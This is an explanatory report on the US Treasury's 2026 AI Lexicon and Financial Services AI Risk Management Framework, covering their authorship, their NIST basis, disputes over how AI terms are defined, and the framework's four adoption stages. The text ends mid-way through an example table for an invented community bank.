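# The US Treasury's AI Lexicon and Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework

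## What Treasury released in February 2026, and who wrote it

The AI Lexicon and the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF) are two voluntary documents on artificial intelligence that the US Treasury released on 19 February 2026 for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The lexicon is a list of definitions. The framework is a kit for managing AI risks, and its main part is a table of 230 control objectives, which are statements of what a firm should achieve to reduce a particular risk. The framework adapts one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published in 2023 for organisations of every kind. A partnership of financial regulators and industry bodies produced both documents and four further resources that came out about a month later.

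### The announcement and the release

On 18 February 2026, the U.S. Treasury Department announced in a press release, *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*, that the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group (AIEOG) had finished its work and that six resources would follow over the month. Treasury released the lexicon and the framework the next day with a second press release, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*.

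*Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, gives 19 February as the release date. The American Bankers Association (ABA), the main trade group for US banks, described both documents on 23 February in ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury releases first of AI resources* (2026). A day later, Lowenstein Sandler was advising clients on how to put the framework into practice. Some later accounts wrongly date the release to 1 March or after.

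Treasury and its industry partners compiled the lexicon's terms from academic publications, government resources and existing standards, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. ABA Banking Journal lists four parts in the framework: a questionnaire a firm uses to determine how far its use of AI has gone, a Risk and Control Matrix that contains the control objectives, a user guidebook, and a reference guide that goes through the objectives. The framework also has a Quick Start Guide for firms that have only begun to use AI. All of the framework's files are on the website of the Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit that helped write it.

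### Regulators, trade bodies and the Cyber Risk Institute

The AIEOG brought together two older bodies, one public and one private. The public one, the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC), consists of 18 federal and state regulatory organisations, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. According to American Banker, it has operated under the President's Working Group on Financial Markets since the attacks of 11 September 2001, to improve coordination among regulators and make the sector more resilient. Luke Pettit, an assistant secretary of the Treasury, chairs it.

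Its private counterpart is the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), an industry-led nonprofit that coordinates the security of critical financial infrastructure. More than 70 organisations belong to it, including JPMorganChase, Mastercard, the American Council of Life Insurers and the Options Clearing Corporation. Deborah Guild of the bank PNC chairs the council, and Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, is vice chair. Treasury and the FSSCC had worked together in this way before, when they published a set of tools for adopting cloud computing securely in July 2024.

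The AIEOG brought senior executives of financial firms together with regulators from the FBIIC and other interested parties, and divided the work into workstreams. The two parent bodies credited the Cyber Risk Institute (CRI) as a co-author of the framework. CRI, a coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, develops common risk management standards for cybersecurity, technology and AI so that firms don't have to satisfy a different checklist for each purpose. According to Lowenstein Sandler, more than 100 financial institutions took part in developing the framework. Small banks also had some input through their trade association, the Independent Community Bankers of America, which reported in *Treasury releases two AI resources* that it had given feedback.

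Calling these "Treasury's" documents is slightly imprecise, though nearly everyone does it. Treasury convened the group and released its first two products. Regulators took part through the FBIIC, but neither press release lists any single regulator as an author, and the framework's only credited co-author from outside the partnership is an industry coalition. The law firm ZwillGen describes the framework as industry-led and warns against applying the lexicon as if it reflected official Treasury views. This distinction affects how much weight either document can carry with a bank examiner or a court.

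### What became of the other four resources

Treasury had planned to publish all six resources by the end of February but missed that date. The FSSCC released the last four instead, as ABA Banking Journal reported on 26 March 2026 in *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions*.

The resource on identity consists of two papers. *Mitigating AI-Powered Attacks Against Identity and Authentication* is for financial firms. It covers ten tactics in three groups, which Biometric Update's *Better Identity Coalition partners on gen-AI fraud threat mitigation guidance* lists as impersonation with deepfakes (fabricated audio or video of a real person), synthetic identity creation, and the use of AI agents to carry out attacks for criminals. The paper also includes countermeasures and a maturity model, a series of steps that lets a firm with few resources start with the basics.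 The companion paper, *Recommendations for Policymakers*, proposes 20 actions for government. Jeremy Grant and Zack Martin of the Better Identity Coalition, which co-chaired the work with the ABA, give two reasons for involving government in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partnership to Help Financial Services Firms Address Gen AI-Related Cyber Risks*. First, federal and state rules govern how a bank verifies a new customer, so banks hesitate to adopt newer tools such as mobile driver's licences until regulators update or clarify those rules. Second, government agencies are the only authoritative issuers of identity credentials in the United States, but few of those credentials exist in digital form.

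*AI and Explainability in Finance: Explainability Challenges, Practices and Recommendations* deals mainly with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. The consultancy Wolf & Company attributes the paper to the Bank Policy Institute and the FSSCC. Its article *AI Explainability* highlights the paper's central distinction between interpretability, a technical understanding of how a model works inside, and explainability, a justification of the model's output that makes sense for the business purpose. A bank might have explainability without much interpretability, which is roughly its position when it buys a large language model from a vendor. The paper's recommendations cover governance, data, limits on prompts, testing, and continued monitoring for changes in a system's behaviour.

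The third resource proposes Data Nutrition Labels, which are standard descriptions of datasets modelled on food labels. A firm can use them to judge whether the data are good enough for an AI system. An FSSCC workstream wrote the resource with PNC, and a companion video shows a label in use. PNC was unusually prominent throughout the project, since its chief executive, William Demchak, was an executive member of the AIEOG and Guild chairs the FSSCC. The last resource, which the ABA co-wrote, is about AI-enhanced fraud. It covers the kinds of attack firms now face, staff and customer training, available controls, and how to respond to an incident such as a deepfake.

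In February, American Banker told readers to expect material on governance and accountability, data integrity and security, fraud and digital identity, and operational resilience. The four papers that appeared cover the subjects the U.S. Treasury Department named: identity, fraud, explainability and data practices. None is devoted to operational resilience. The discrepancy most likely comes from the announcement of 18 February, in which Treasury described the subjects of all the workstreams together. Those included governance, which belongs mostly to the framework.

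### Why the partnership took this on

Treasury presented both documents as a way of carrying out the AI Action Plan, the policy programme that the White House published on 23 July 2025, but at least some of the work in the series began before the plan existed. Grant and Martin wrote, after the identity papers had appeared in 2026, that they had co-chaired the identity workstream for the previous 18 months. It must have begun around the autumn of 2024, under the previous administration and most of a year before the plan. Nextgov's *New Treasury initiative targets improved cyber risk management for AI tools* (2026) went further than Treasury and reported that the AIEOG came out of the plan. The AIEOG may have been set up later to cover work already under way.

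Treasury had documented the needs behind the six resources even earlier, in a March 2024 study of AI and cybersecurity in finance. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the study's finding that participants did not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant. Firms also told Treasury that they wanted a kind of nutrition label for the generative AI they bought from vendors, showing what data had gone into it. Treasury suggested expanding the NIST framework and tailoring it to financial services, and noted that smaller institutions generally lacked the data and expertise to build their own anti-fraud AI. The lexicon, the framework, the data labels and the fraud paper appear to address these points one by one.

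A broader report from the U.S. Treasury Department, *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, followed in December 2024. It summarised public replies to a request for information and added recommendations. The replies covered traditional and generative AI, how firms use them internally and with customers, and the risks, beginning with data privacy, security and quality. Wolf & Company reads the explainability paper as a response to this report, which in its view identified risks that older guidance on banks' models had missed, such as bias and dependence on outside suppliers.

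The Action Plan did change the stated purpose. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes the plan as a roadmap anchored in Executive Order 14179, with which President Trump had rescinded earlier federal directives on AI. The plan emphasizes American leadership, while Treasury emphasized speed in February 2026. Paras Malik, Treasury's chief AI officer, said that the documents should help institutions "move faster with AI by reducing uncertainty". The reasoning is that a bank's engineers, lawyers and risk staff use the same words differently and follow uneven practices, which makes AI hard to govern and supervise. Common terms and a common method would let a firm approve a project sooner. This argument is plausible but unproven, since neither press release contains evidence that a lack of definitions had held firms back.

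The second aim was to strengthen cybersecurity, and the third was to help small and mid-sized firms. Cory Wilson, the Treasury official responsible for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection, singled out those firms in Treasury's first announcement. The case for helping them is fairly strong, because a large bank can pay specialists to turn general principles into procedures, while a community bank typically relies on outside suppliers for its technology. David Brumley of the security firm Bugcrowd told American Banker that a significant gap in AI governance is whether small and midsize firms can reasonably manage third-party risks. Treasury also mentioned consumer protection and the adoption of American AI systems around the world.

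### The NIST framework underneath

The FS AI RMF adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), which Congress directed NIST to write in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST released it on 26 January 2023, after a request for information, several workshops and two public drafts. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the framework is meant to help organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI to manage the risks and make their systems more trustworthy. It is voluntary and deliberately not specific to any sector or application.

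NIST argues that AI needs its own framework, despite the many existing standards for ordinary software, because AI systems fail in different ways. The data a system depends on can change over time, sometimes suddenly, and degrade the system in ways that are hard to understand. AI systems and the settings they are used in are often so complex that failures are hard to detect. Outcomes also depend partly on who operates the system, for what purpose, and in what social setting.

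NIST sorts the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose a mid-sized bank buys a model that scores small-business loan applications.

- **Govern** is the setting of policy and responsibility. The bank's board decides how much risk of wrong decisions it will accept, names an executive who answers for the model, and lays down who may approve a change to it.
- **Map** is the study of context. Staff record what the model is for, whom it affects, and what happens to an applicant if the score is wrong. They ask the vendor about the training data, and may learn that it came from companies much larger than the bank's own customers.
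- **Measure** is testing. The bank compares the defaults that the model predicted with those that occurred, checks approval rates across groups of applicants, and repeats the exercise as the economy changes.
- **Manage** is action on the results. If errors on newly founded businesses exceed the board's limit, the bank sends those applications to a loan officer, has the vendor retrain the model, or stops using it.

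Govern applies to everything an organisation does with AI. The other three functions can apply to a single system at particular points in its life. NIST divides each function into categories and then subcategories, which describe outcomes. It also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, which the bank can use as targets when measuring and managing its systems. For the loan model, they mean roughly the following.

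| Characteristic | What the bank would want of the loan model |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Scores predict defaults, and continue to do so for new applicants |
| Safe | A malfunction does not do serious harm before someone can step in |
| Secure and resilient | Outsiders cannot steer the scores, and lending can continue if the model goes down |
| Accountable and transparent | A named person answers for the model, and records show how the bank chose and changed it |
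| Explainable and interpretable | Staff understand what a score means and can tell a rejected applicant the reasons |
| Privacy-enhanced | The model uses no more personal data than it needs |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Qualified owners do not lose out because of race or sex, including through a stand-in such as a postcode |

These can conflict. A more complicated model may predict defaults better but be harder to explain to a rejected applicant. Several also overlap with duties lenders already have. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a vendor's handbook, pairs explainability with adverse-action notices, the letters in which US lenders give their reasons for refusing credit. It pairs fairness with the testing that fair-lending law leads banks to do.

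The NIST framework makes no such connections because it has to apply to hospitals and carmakers as well as banks. It lists outcomes to aim for, and compliance officers must work out on their own what a lender should do about each. The FS AI RMF is supposed to fill that gap, and the FSSCC calls it "an operationalization" of NIST's framework.

The NIST framework underlying the FS AI RMF is also changing. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and released a concept note for another on critical infrastructure on 7 April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*. More important for the FS AI RMF, the Action Plan directed NIST to revise the core text and eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists this among the agency's tasks under the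 plan, and NIST's website describes the revision as in progress. The partnership therefore built its first version on a text that NIST was already rewriting. Of the seven characteristics, fairness is probably the most likely to be reworded as a result, though whether it will be remains unclear.

On 29 September 2026, seven months after Treasury published an agreed vocabulary for AI, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. The topic page that NIST opened in 2017 is already titled *Super intelligence*, but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

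## How the AI Lexicon defines its terms

Treasury's AI Lexicon is a glossary for people who deal with the same system in different jobs. A bank's software engineer who talks about a chatbot's "guardrails" usually means code that blocks certain answers. A compliance officer may take the word to mean a written policy on what staff can use the chatbot for. If the bank requires guardrails before launch, the two could sign off on different things.

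### What the lexicon covers, and its disclaimer

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the partnership concentrated on common terms that take on a particular meaning when financial firms use AI. Besides guardrails, the examples in ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) include "hallucination" (a false statement that a generative system presents as fact), "prompt injection" (an attack that plants instructions in the text a system reads), "AI governance" and "third-party AI risk". The last two are management terms that a general computing dictionary would probably leave out.

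Since the definitions come from existing standards, academic work and government publications, firms should find much of the wording familiar. Krieg DeVault's *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions* adds that AI service providers contributed, along with financial institutions and public bodies. Some of the companies that sell AI to banks thus helped with a glossary that banks may later use to question them. These vendors have an interest in how broadly a bank defines the failures that vendors must report, though their involvement isn't necessarily a defect, because they know their own products best.

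According to ZwillGen's summary of the disclaimer, the lexicon is optional and does not control legal interpretation, regulators' oversight reports, supervisory statements, international agreements or private contracts. The disclaimer is probably there because definitions determine how far a rule extends. If a state law required lenders to disclose their use of AI but left the term vague, a controlling federal glossary would determine which lenders had to comply, even though no legislature had voted on its definition.

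Although the lexicon's disclaimer excludes private contracts, a bank and a vendor can still copy a definition into their agreement, and it then binds them because they agreed to it. The disclaimer weakens the argument that a word the parties left undefined must carry the lexicon's meaning. ZwillGen expects the definitions to help with vendor questionnaires, service descriptions, incident reports and audit clauses. It advises firms that borrow a definition to adapt it to the rest of the agreement, including its warranties and limits on liability.

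### Terms that affect what a bank does

Federal agencies, companies and industry bodies already define the main AI terms in conflicting ways, and the differences affect what a bank has to test, record and approve. The definitions below come from these organizations, not from the lexicon.

The usual reference point for defining "artificial intelligence" in US law is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which also directed NIST to write its framework. In the act, Congress defined AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, to meet objectives set by humans (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)). Under the definition, these systems take in data from machines and people, use automated analysis to turn it into a model, and use the model to formulate options. The Pentagon reproduces this text in its own AI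 glossary and warns that the term is "continuously evolving". When Treasury asked the financial industry about AI in June 2024, it adopted a definition that begins with the same words, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024).

Other agencies define AI differently. NIST (2026) said in a March webinar that people use "AI" to mean many different systems. Its own definition, from the 2023 framework, is wider than the statute's. It covers any engineered or machine-based system that can produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for a given set of objectives, and doesn't require that a human set those objectives. This could matter when one AI agent hands tasks to another, since a literal reader of the statute might say that the second agent's objectives came from a machine. Under the first test in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *AI Definitions & Concepts*, a system counts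 as AI if it performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or if it can learn from experience and improve with data.

A bank that defines AI broadly may have to add hundreds of old scoring formulas to its AI inventory and spend staff time documenting many that pose little risk. A narrow definition keeps the inventory short but may leave out an ageing program used to turn down thousands of applicants a year.

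Companies disagree even more about AI agents. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares leading firms' definitions on seven features, including memory, planning and reliance on a large language model. Autonomy is the only feature they all require, but they differ on what counts as autonomy. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey suggests a customer service chatbot is a rudimentary agent. Some definitions would even cover a chatbot that follows fixed rules.

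Suppose a bank's risk committee must approve every agent. On McKinsey's reading, the committee would have to consider a chatbot that only answers questions about branch hours. If the bank used the word only for systems that plan or learn, the committee might never see a simple script authorized to send payments. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, uses a similar example in the framework it gave its examiners in November 2026. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

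Explainability is also difficult because people use the word for answers to different questions. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a February meeting of a UK group of financial firms, technology companies and academics, where one member distinguished between explaining a system's overall behaviour and explaining its individual decisions. Staff who validate a credit model mostly need the overall explanation, while a rejected borrower needs to know why the system made that particular decision.

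The U.S. Department of the Interior (2025) defines explainability as a system's capacity to provide clear, understandable reasoning behind its outputs. A language model can meet this definition too easily, because it can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, whether or not that reason played a part in producing the answer.

The Cyber Risk Institute (CRI), co-author of the FS AI RMF, wants supervisors to ask instead for testing, monitoring and documentation as the main ways to achieve transparency. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, CRI argues that firms may be unable to show exactly how a complex model reached a particular output. Under CRI's approach, a bank could use a purchased language model whose inner workings none of its staff can describe. If the bank's policy demanded a true account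 of every decision, it probably couldn't use that model to decide on loans, though it might still use it to draft letters.

CRI used the same reply to propose two additions to the Board's glossary. One is "confabulation", which it calls an essential refinement of "hallucination". In CRI's definition, a system confabulates when its response is internally consistent and seemingly logical but factually wrong or disconnected from real-world data. For example, a chatbot would be confabulating if it told a customer, in a well-argued paragraph, that the bank waives overdraft fees for the first month when no such waiver exists. If the chatbot quoted a fee of $25 in one sentence and $35 in the next, most people would also call that a hallucination. But the answer contradicts itself, so it falls outside CRI's definition of confabulation, and a bank that logged only confabulations would miss it.

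CRI's wording also covers a case that it perhaps shouldn't, in which the bank loads an out-of-date fee schedule and the chatbot repeats it accurately. The answer counts because it is coherent and wrong, but the fault is in the document, so replacing the model would waste the bank's money.

The other proposed addition is "AI red-teaming". CRI defines it as adversarial testing in which people from several disciplines simulate realistic risks throughout a system's life to find vulnerabilities, flaws in logic or biases from training. CRI wants firms to distinguish this from ordinary penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a network. The distinction would add to a bank's costs, because the bank could not present the results of its annual penetration test as red-teaming of its loan model.

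"Human in the loop" may be the term that most affects a bank's costs. In the OCC's framework, as described in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it generally means that a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. "Human on the loop" means that a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. If an agent handles 10,000 payments a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, prior approval would take about 83 hours of work a day, or more than ten full-time staff. Two or three people might be enough to monitor the same agent from a dashboard. If the bank's policy promises a human in the loop but its managers read this as monitoring, the bank avoids most of the staffing cost but loses most of the control that prior approval would provide.

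The strict reading is hard to maintain when firms use AI agents. Members of the UK group expected human review to become more difficult as firms adopt agents and move from back-office to market-facing uses. FSOC (2026) notes similar difficulties in its record of a roundtable held by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of US regulators. A bank may therefore be tempted to keep the phrase but loosen its meaning. A written definition would at least make that change visible.

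### A vendor's promise to report changes to its "AI"

For example, a bank might buy three products from a vendor that promises 30 days' notice of any change to its "AI" but doesn't define the word. One is a fraud filter with fixed rules that analysts wrote, such as blocking any card payment above $5,000 from a new device abroad. Another is a credit score, a statistical formula that the vendor fitted to past loans. The third is a chatbot built on a large language model. If the vendor changes one of these products, whether the bank is entitled to notice depends on which definition of AI a judge or arbitrator applies.

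| Product | Federal statute | NIST | U.S. Department of Transportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-based fraud filter | Doubtful. It makes decisions, but analysts wrote the rules and it builds no model from data | Yes | Arguable. It runs without much oversight, but doesn't learn |
| Statistical credit score | Yes | Yes | Yes if the vendor refits it to new data, otherwise arguable |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

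The fraud filter is hard to classify under the statute because the answer depends on how the second sentence of the definition is read. If that sentence lists requirements, the filter is not AI, because it doesn't infer anything from a model. If it only describes how AI systems usually work, the filter qualifies under the first sentence alone. Many bankers would be surprised to hear either the filter or the credit score called AI, since banks used both kinds of tool long before chatbots existed.

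If the vendor lowered the filter's threshold from $5,000 to $500, far more customers would have their cards declined abroad, and the bank might learn of the change from their complaints. The vendor could say in good faith that it had not changed its AI, yet it would have to give notice of a trivial adjustment to the chatbot's tone.

If a notice clause adopted both the definition of "model" and the scope of the bank supervisors' guidance, it would cover only the credit score. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that on 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC revised their guidance on how banks manage the risks of models and narrowed the definition of the term. According to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, the new definition excludes rule-based deterministic processes, so the clause would not cover the fraud filter. The guidance also leaves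 generative and agentic AI out of its scope, so the clause would not cover the chatbot either.

A better clause would avoid the problem by naming the products, or by covering any change to software that approves, declines, scores or exchanges messages with the bank's customers. It should also say whether changes made further up the supply chain count, because no definition of AI settles that. Members of the UK group observed that firms may have little control over updates that outside suppliers introduce, often at short notice. In the example, the company that makes the underlying language model might update it while the chatbot vendor does nothing, and the vendor could then deny having changed anything.

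### Whether shared definitions improve oversight

The U.S. Treasury Department expected that clearing up confusion over terms would also make supervision more consistent. For example, if one bank treats its credit scores as AI and another doesn't, a survey will show a difference in AI use that isn't real. World Commerce Review's *Regulating AI in the financial sector* makes the same point internationally, arguing that without an agreed definition, authorities understand less about where financial firms use AI and where the risks may be higher.

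The CSIS brief adds that unclear definitions of "agent" can cause problems when the armed forces buy and test AI. A purchasing document might ask for "agentic capabilities" without specifying what the system should do, so vendors can meet the requirement in name with very different products. A vendor may call basic automation an agent to charge more, or call a powerful system an assistant to avoid scrutiny. Testing is also harder, because no standard test can suit both a short script and a system that works for hours without supervision. A community bank could face the same problems if it is comparing two vendors' "agents" and has no specialist to check what the products do. But the brief's evidence is mainly a comparison of company definitions, and it gives no example of a purchase that went wrong.

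CSIS also proposes a different solution from Treasury's. It wants buyers to classify each system by its place in the organisation's work, what it can start without approval, and who is responsible for its actions, and vendors to provide this information on a standard sheet. A glossary entry for "AI agent" can't supply any of these facts. Two banks might agree on the definition while one lets its agent propose payments and the other lets its agent send them, and that difference would matter most to a supervisor. The CSIS argument therefore supports Treasury's account of the problem more than it supports a lexicon as the solution.

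The disclaimer especially weakens Treasury's claim about supervision, because a glossary that does not control supervisory statements can make supervision more consistent only if examiners choose to use it. Two other AI glossaries were published in April 2026. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Cyber Glossary* (2026) was published for much the same stated reason as Treasury's, the lack of a shared language among clinical, technical and compliance staff. AICPA, the accountants' institute, published *The Glossary of AI Terms* (2026) for use in accounting and finance, and a bank's external auditors may well use it rather than Treasury's. A vendor that serves hospitals, banks and accounting firms now has three glossaries to reconcile. At the UK meeting, a member warned against sector-specific definitions because AI providers serve many sectors and need clarity across all of them.

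Official sources can also define terms badly. The Interior Department's glossary describes generative AI as a type of AI that can understand, learn and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks, much as people do. This is the usual description of artificial general intelligence, a different and much more ambitious idea. A bank that copied the glossary's definition could conclude that its chatbot was not generative AI. Such mistakes can spread when many organisations draw on each other's glossaries.

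Shared definitions probably help people inside a firm understand each other, which Cooley gives as the lexicon's stated goal. The case that they improve oversight is weaker, except for surveys and inventories, where everyone has to count the same things.

### "Super Intelligence" and the OCC's lexicon

The government soon changed its own term for AI to "super intelligence". It did so in September through Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The president also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). The deadline passed on 28 November, but Kratsios does not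 appear to have published a definition by early December.

The new name already had a meaning. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, and Defense One's *'Super Intelligence': the president's new term for AI, explained* (2026) pointed out before the signing that the president was taking over a term of art. On 23 September, two members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as one type of AI. Six days later, the order applied nearly the same word to every AI system that a federal agency might discuss, including those that banks use for credit scoring.

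The OCC adopted the new term on 4 November, when it issued its framework for examiners. A footnote defines Super Intelligence as the technologies that the term "artificial intelligence" previously covered under 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The first half restores the definition that Congress wrote in 2020, so the new term covers the same systems. It's hard to see what the second half adds for an examiner, since a bank can't list a system's promise in an inventory. Morrison Foerster's summary of the definition omits the second half.

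The OCC attached a technical lexicon to the framework as an appendix, nine months after Treasury released one for the whole financial sector. Treasury's lexicon is for banks, insurers, vendors and regulators, and its disclaimer excludes supervisory statements. The OCC's lexicon supplements a document that examiners may use when they visit a national bank. Morrison Foerster notes that this document doesn't create enforceable requirements either, but a national bank would still be sensible to learn the OCC's usage before an examination. Insurers don't have that reason to learn it, because the OCC doesn't supervise them.

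The mismatch is an inconvenience for most firms. A national bank could keep the title "AI inventory" and add a line to its policy saying that "AI" includes whatever a regulator calls SI. Older contracts need more care, because a search for "AI" will not find a clause that uses the new term, and a reader who knows the research meaning of "super intelligence" might think the clause covers almost nothing.

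Krieg DeVault reported that the lexicon would be updated as AI technology advances. The revisions could be similar in scale to those in the second edition of a comparable vocabulary, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, for which experts called for outside comments, then added 13 terms and amended 24. Treasury does not appear to have issued a second edition of its lexicon by early December 2026. It is unclear whether the September order requires Treasury to rename the lexicon, which the department wrote with an industry council before the order was issued.

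## How the questionnaire sorts firms into four adoption stages

A firm using the FS AI RMF starts with the AI Adoption Stage Questionnaire, a self-assessment of how it uses AI. Its answers place it in one of four stages. The stage determines how many control objectives apply: 21 at Initial, 126 at Minimal, 193 at Evolving and all 230 at Embedded.

### How a firm fills it in

People in any role, from engineers to lawyers, can use the framework if they have a basic understanding of AI and risk management, according to KPMG's guide *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). KPMG is a consultancy that contributed to the framework. A bank would probably need people from several roles to answer the questionnaire, since the manager who signs vendor contracts may not know what tellers paste into a chatbot.

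The questionnaire covers six dimensions. Business impact is how much the firm's results and decisions depend on AI. Governance is the firm's AI policies and its oversight of AI use. The deployment model is how and where the AI runs, for example in one isolated application or in a service that customers use. Third-party AI use is the firm's reliance on outside suppliers, and organisational goals are what the firm wants AI to achieve. Data sensitivity and criticality depend on the information the AI handles, so a tool that reads marketing copy ranks below one that reads account records.

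On each dimension, the firm compares its practices with statements describing different levels of AI use. The answers will often point to different stages. According to FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026), the firm resolves this by starting at Stage 4 (Embedded), working down towards Stage 1, and stopping at the first stage where any of the six statements applies.

The firm's stage is therefore the highest one it reaches on any dimension. If s₁ to s₆ are the highest stages whose statements fit the firm on the six dimensions, numbered from 1 to 4, then

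stage = max(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅, s₆).

The questionnaire places a firm at the highest stage among its answers, so a bank with five answers at Minimal and one at Embedded counts as Embedded. Averaging the answers, with Minimal as 2 and Embedded as 4, would give about 2.3 and leave the bank at Minimal. Using the highest answer is more cautious, because five harmless uses of AI can't offset a dangerous one. But a disagreement over a single statement can add dozens of control objectives.

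### What AI does at each stage

The table condenses KPMG's descriptions of the stages. FTI Consulting and the accounting firm Schneider Downs both give the number of objectives for each stage. The numbers are cumulative, so a firm that moves up a stage keeps all its earlier objectives.

| Stage | What AI does in the firm | Technology and data | Objectives | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Plays no part in critical functions or business decisions | Older systems, with no modern AI and no in-house model development | 21 | |
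| Minimal | Helps with non-critical tasks in isolated applications | AI does not face customers or handle sensitive data | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | Drives some outcomes, but not critical business decisions | Wider use of AI and more data, but no in-house models | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | Works autonomously in critical functions, across the firm | Sensitive data or in-house models | 230 | 37 |

Commentators disagree about what the Initial stage means. KPMG's short label for it is "Features limited and protective methods", whose grammar is unclear. Schneider Downs takes this to mean that the firm has few AI features and few protections. In *Finding Your AI North Star*, Jon Waldman (2026) of the security firm SBS CyberSecurity reads it as limited, protective uses of AI, which would suit a bank whose only AI is a spam filter. A news article, *US Treasury publishes AI risk Guidebook for financial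 institutions* (2026), more plainly describes a firm that has little or no AI in operation and may only be considering it. This last reading fits best with the rest of KPMG's description.

The Evolving stage is a more serious problem because KPMG's summary of it seems to contradict itself. KPMG labels the stage "high-risk production applications" but describes it as excluding the use of AI for critical business decisions. Schneider Downs uses the same label and Waldman uses a very similar one, so the phrase probably comes from the framework's own files, but neither mentions the exclusion.

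FTI Consulting, which cites the framework's Guidebook, offers a way to reconcile the two. It says its example bank probably falls below Evolving and Embedded because the bank's AI doesn't make autonomous decisions, transform critical functions, or process highly sensitive data through systems that outsiders can reach. If exposure of sensitive data is enough to make an application high-risk, a chatbot that can look up account balances belongs at Evolving even though it makes no decisions, because it could reveal a balance to the wrong person. Loan approval would then belong at Embedded. A bank that relied on the label alone might put its loan model at Evolving and leave out 37 objectives, so it should work from the Guidebook's statements rather than a summary.

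KPMG's descriptions also suggest that a firm with in-house models belongs at the Embedded stage, even if the models are modest. This would include a bank whose analysts fitted a credit score to past loans ten years ago, if the bank counts the score as AI. Most definitions that federal agencies use would include it.

### Why the largest step comes first

Moving from Initial to Minimal multiplies the number of objectives by six, adding 105 of the 230 (46%). The later steps add 29% and 16%. Adding the most objectives at the first step may seem backwards, since a bank that lets staff summarise emails with AI has taken on much less risk than one that lets AI approve loans.

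This is probably because much of the work of managing AI comes with the first tool. Once a bank has one AI tool, it needs an owner, rules for staff, a way to vet the vendor, some testing and a plan for when the tool fails. A second and third tool can use the same arrangements. A firm at the Initial stage has little to own or test, so most of these objectives don't apply until it starts using AI.

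The stage with 21 objectives will therefore rarely apply to a small bank. Brendt Lauck of the accounting firm Eide Bailly told a community bankers' magazine that such banks were "just getting their feet wet" by using Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT to summarise emails and draft documents (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*). A bank that does only this already uses AI for non-critical tasks, which fits the Minimal stage, so it would realistically start with 126 objectives.

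If one compliance officer needed four hours to check and document each objective, the 21 objectives at Initial would take about two weeks of full-time work, and the 126 at Minimal more than twelve weeks. The four-hour figure is an assumption, and it may be too high for some objectives because banks already vet vendors and plan for incidents. FTI Consulting expects its example bank to already have versions of the controls its chatbot needs. It is less confident about general assistants, because banks may never have set rules for a tool that staff think of as office software.

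The size of the step could also discourage the smallest banks from trying AI, or from admitting that they have, even though Treasury wanted the framework to speed up adoption. The framework is voluntary, so a bank can take on the 105 objectives gradually, but a cautious board may think it has to meet them all at once.

### An invented community bank

An imaginary community bank uses three AI tools. A vendor's chatbot answers customers' questions about fees and opening hours. The bank's payment processor scores card payments for fraud risk, and a bank employee decides whether to hold the high-risk ones. Staff use a general-purpose AI assistant to summarise emails and draft letters, under a one-page policy that forbids them to enter customer data.

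| Dimension | The bank's situation | Highest stage that fits |
|---|---|---|
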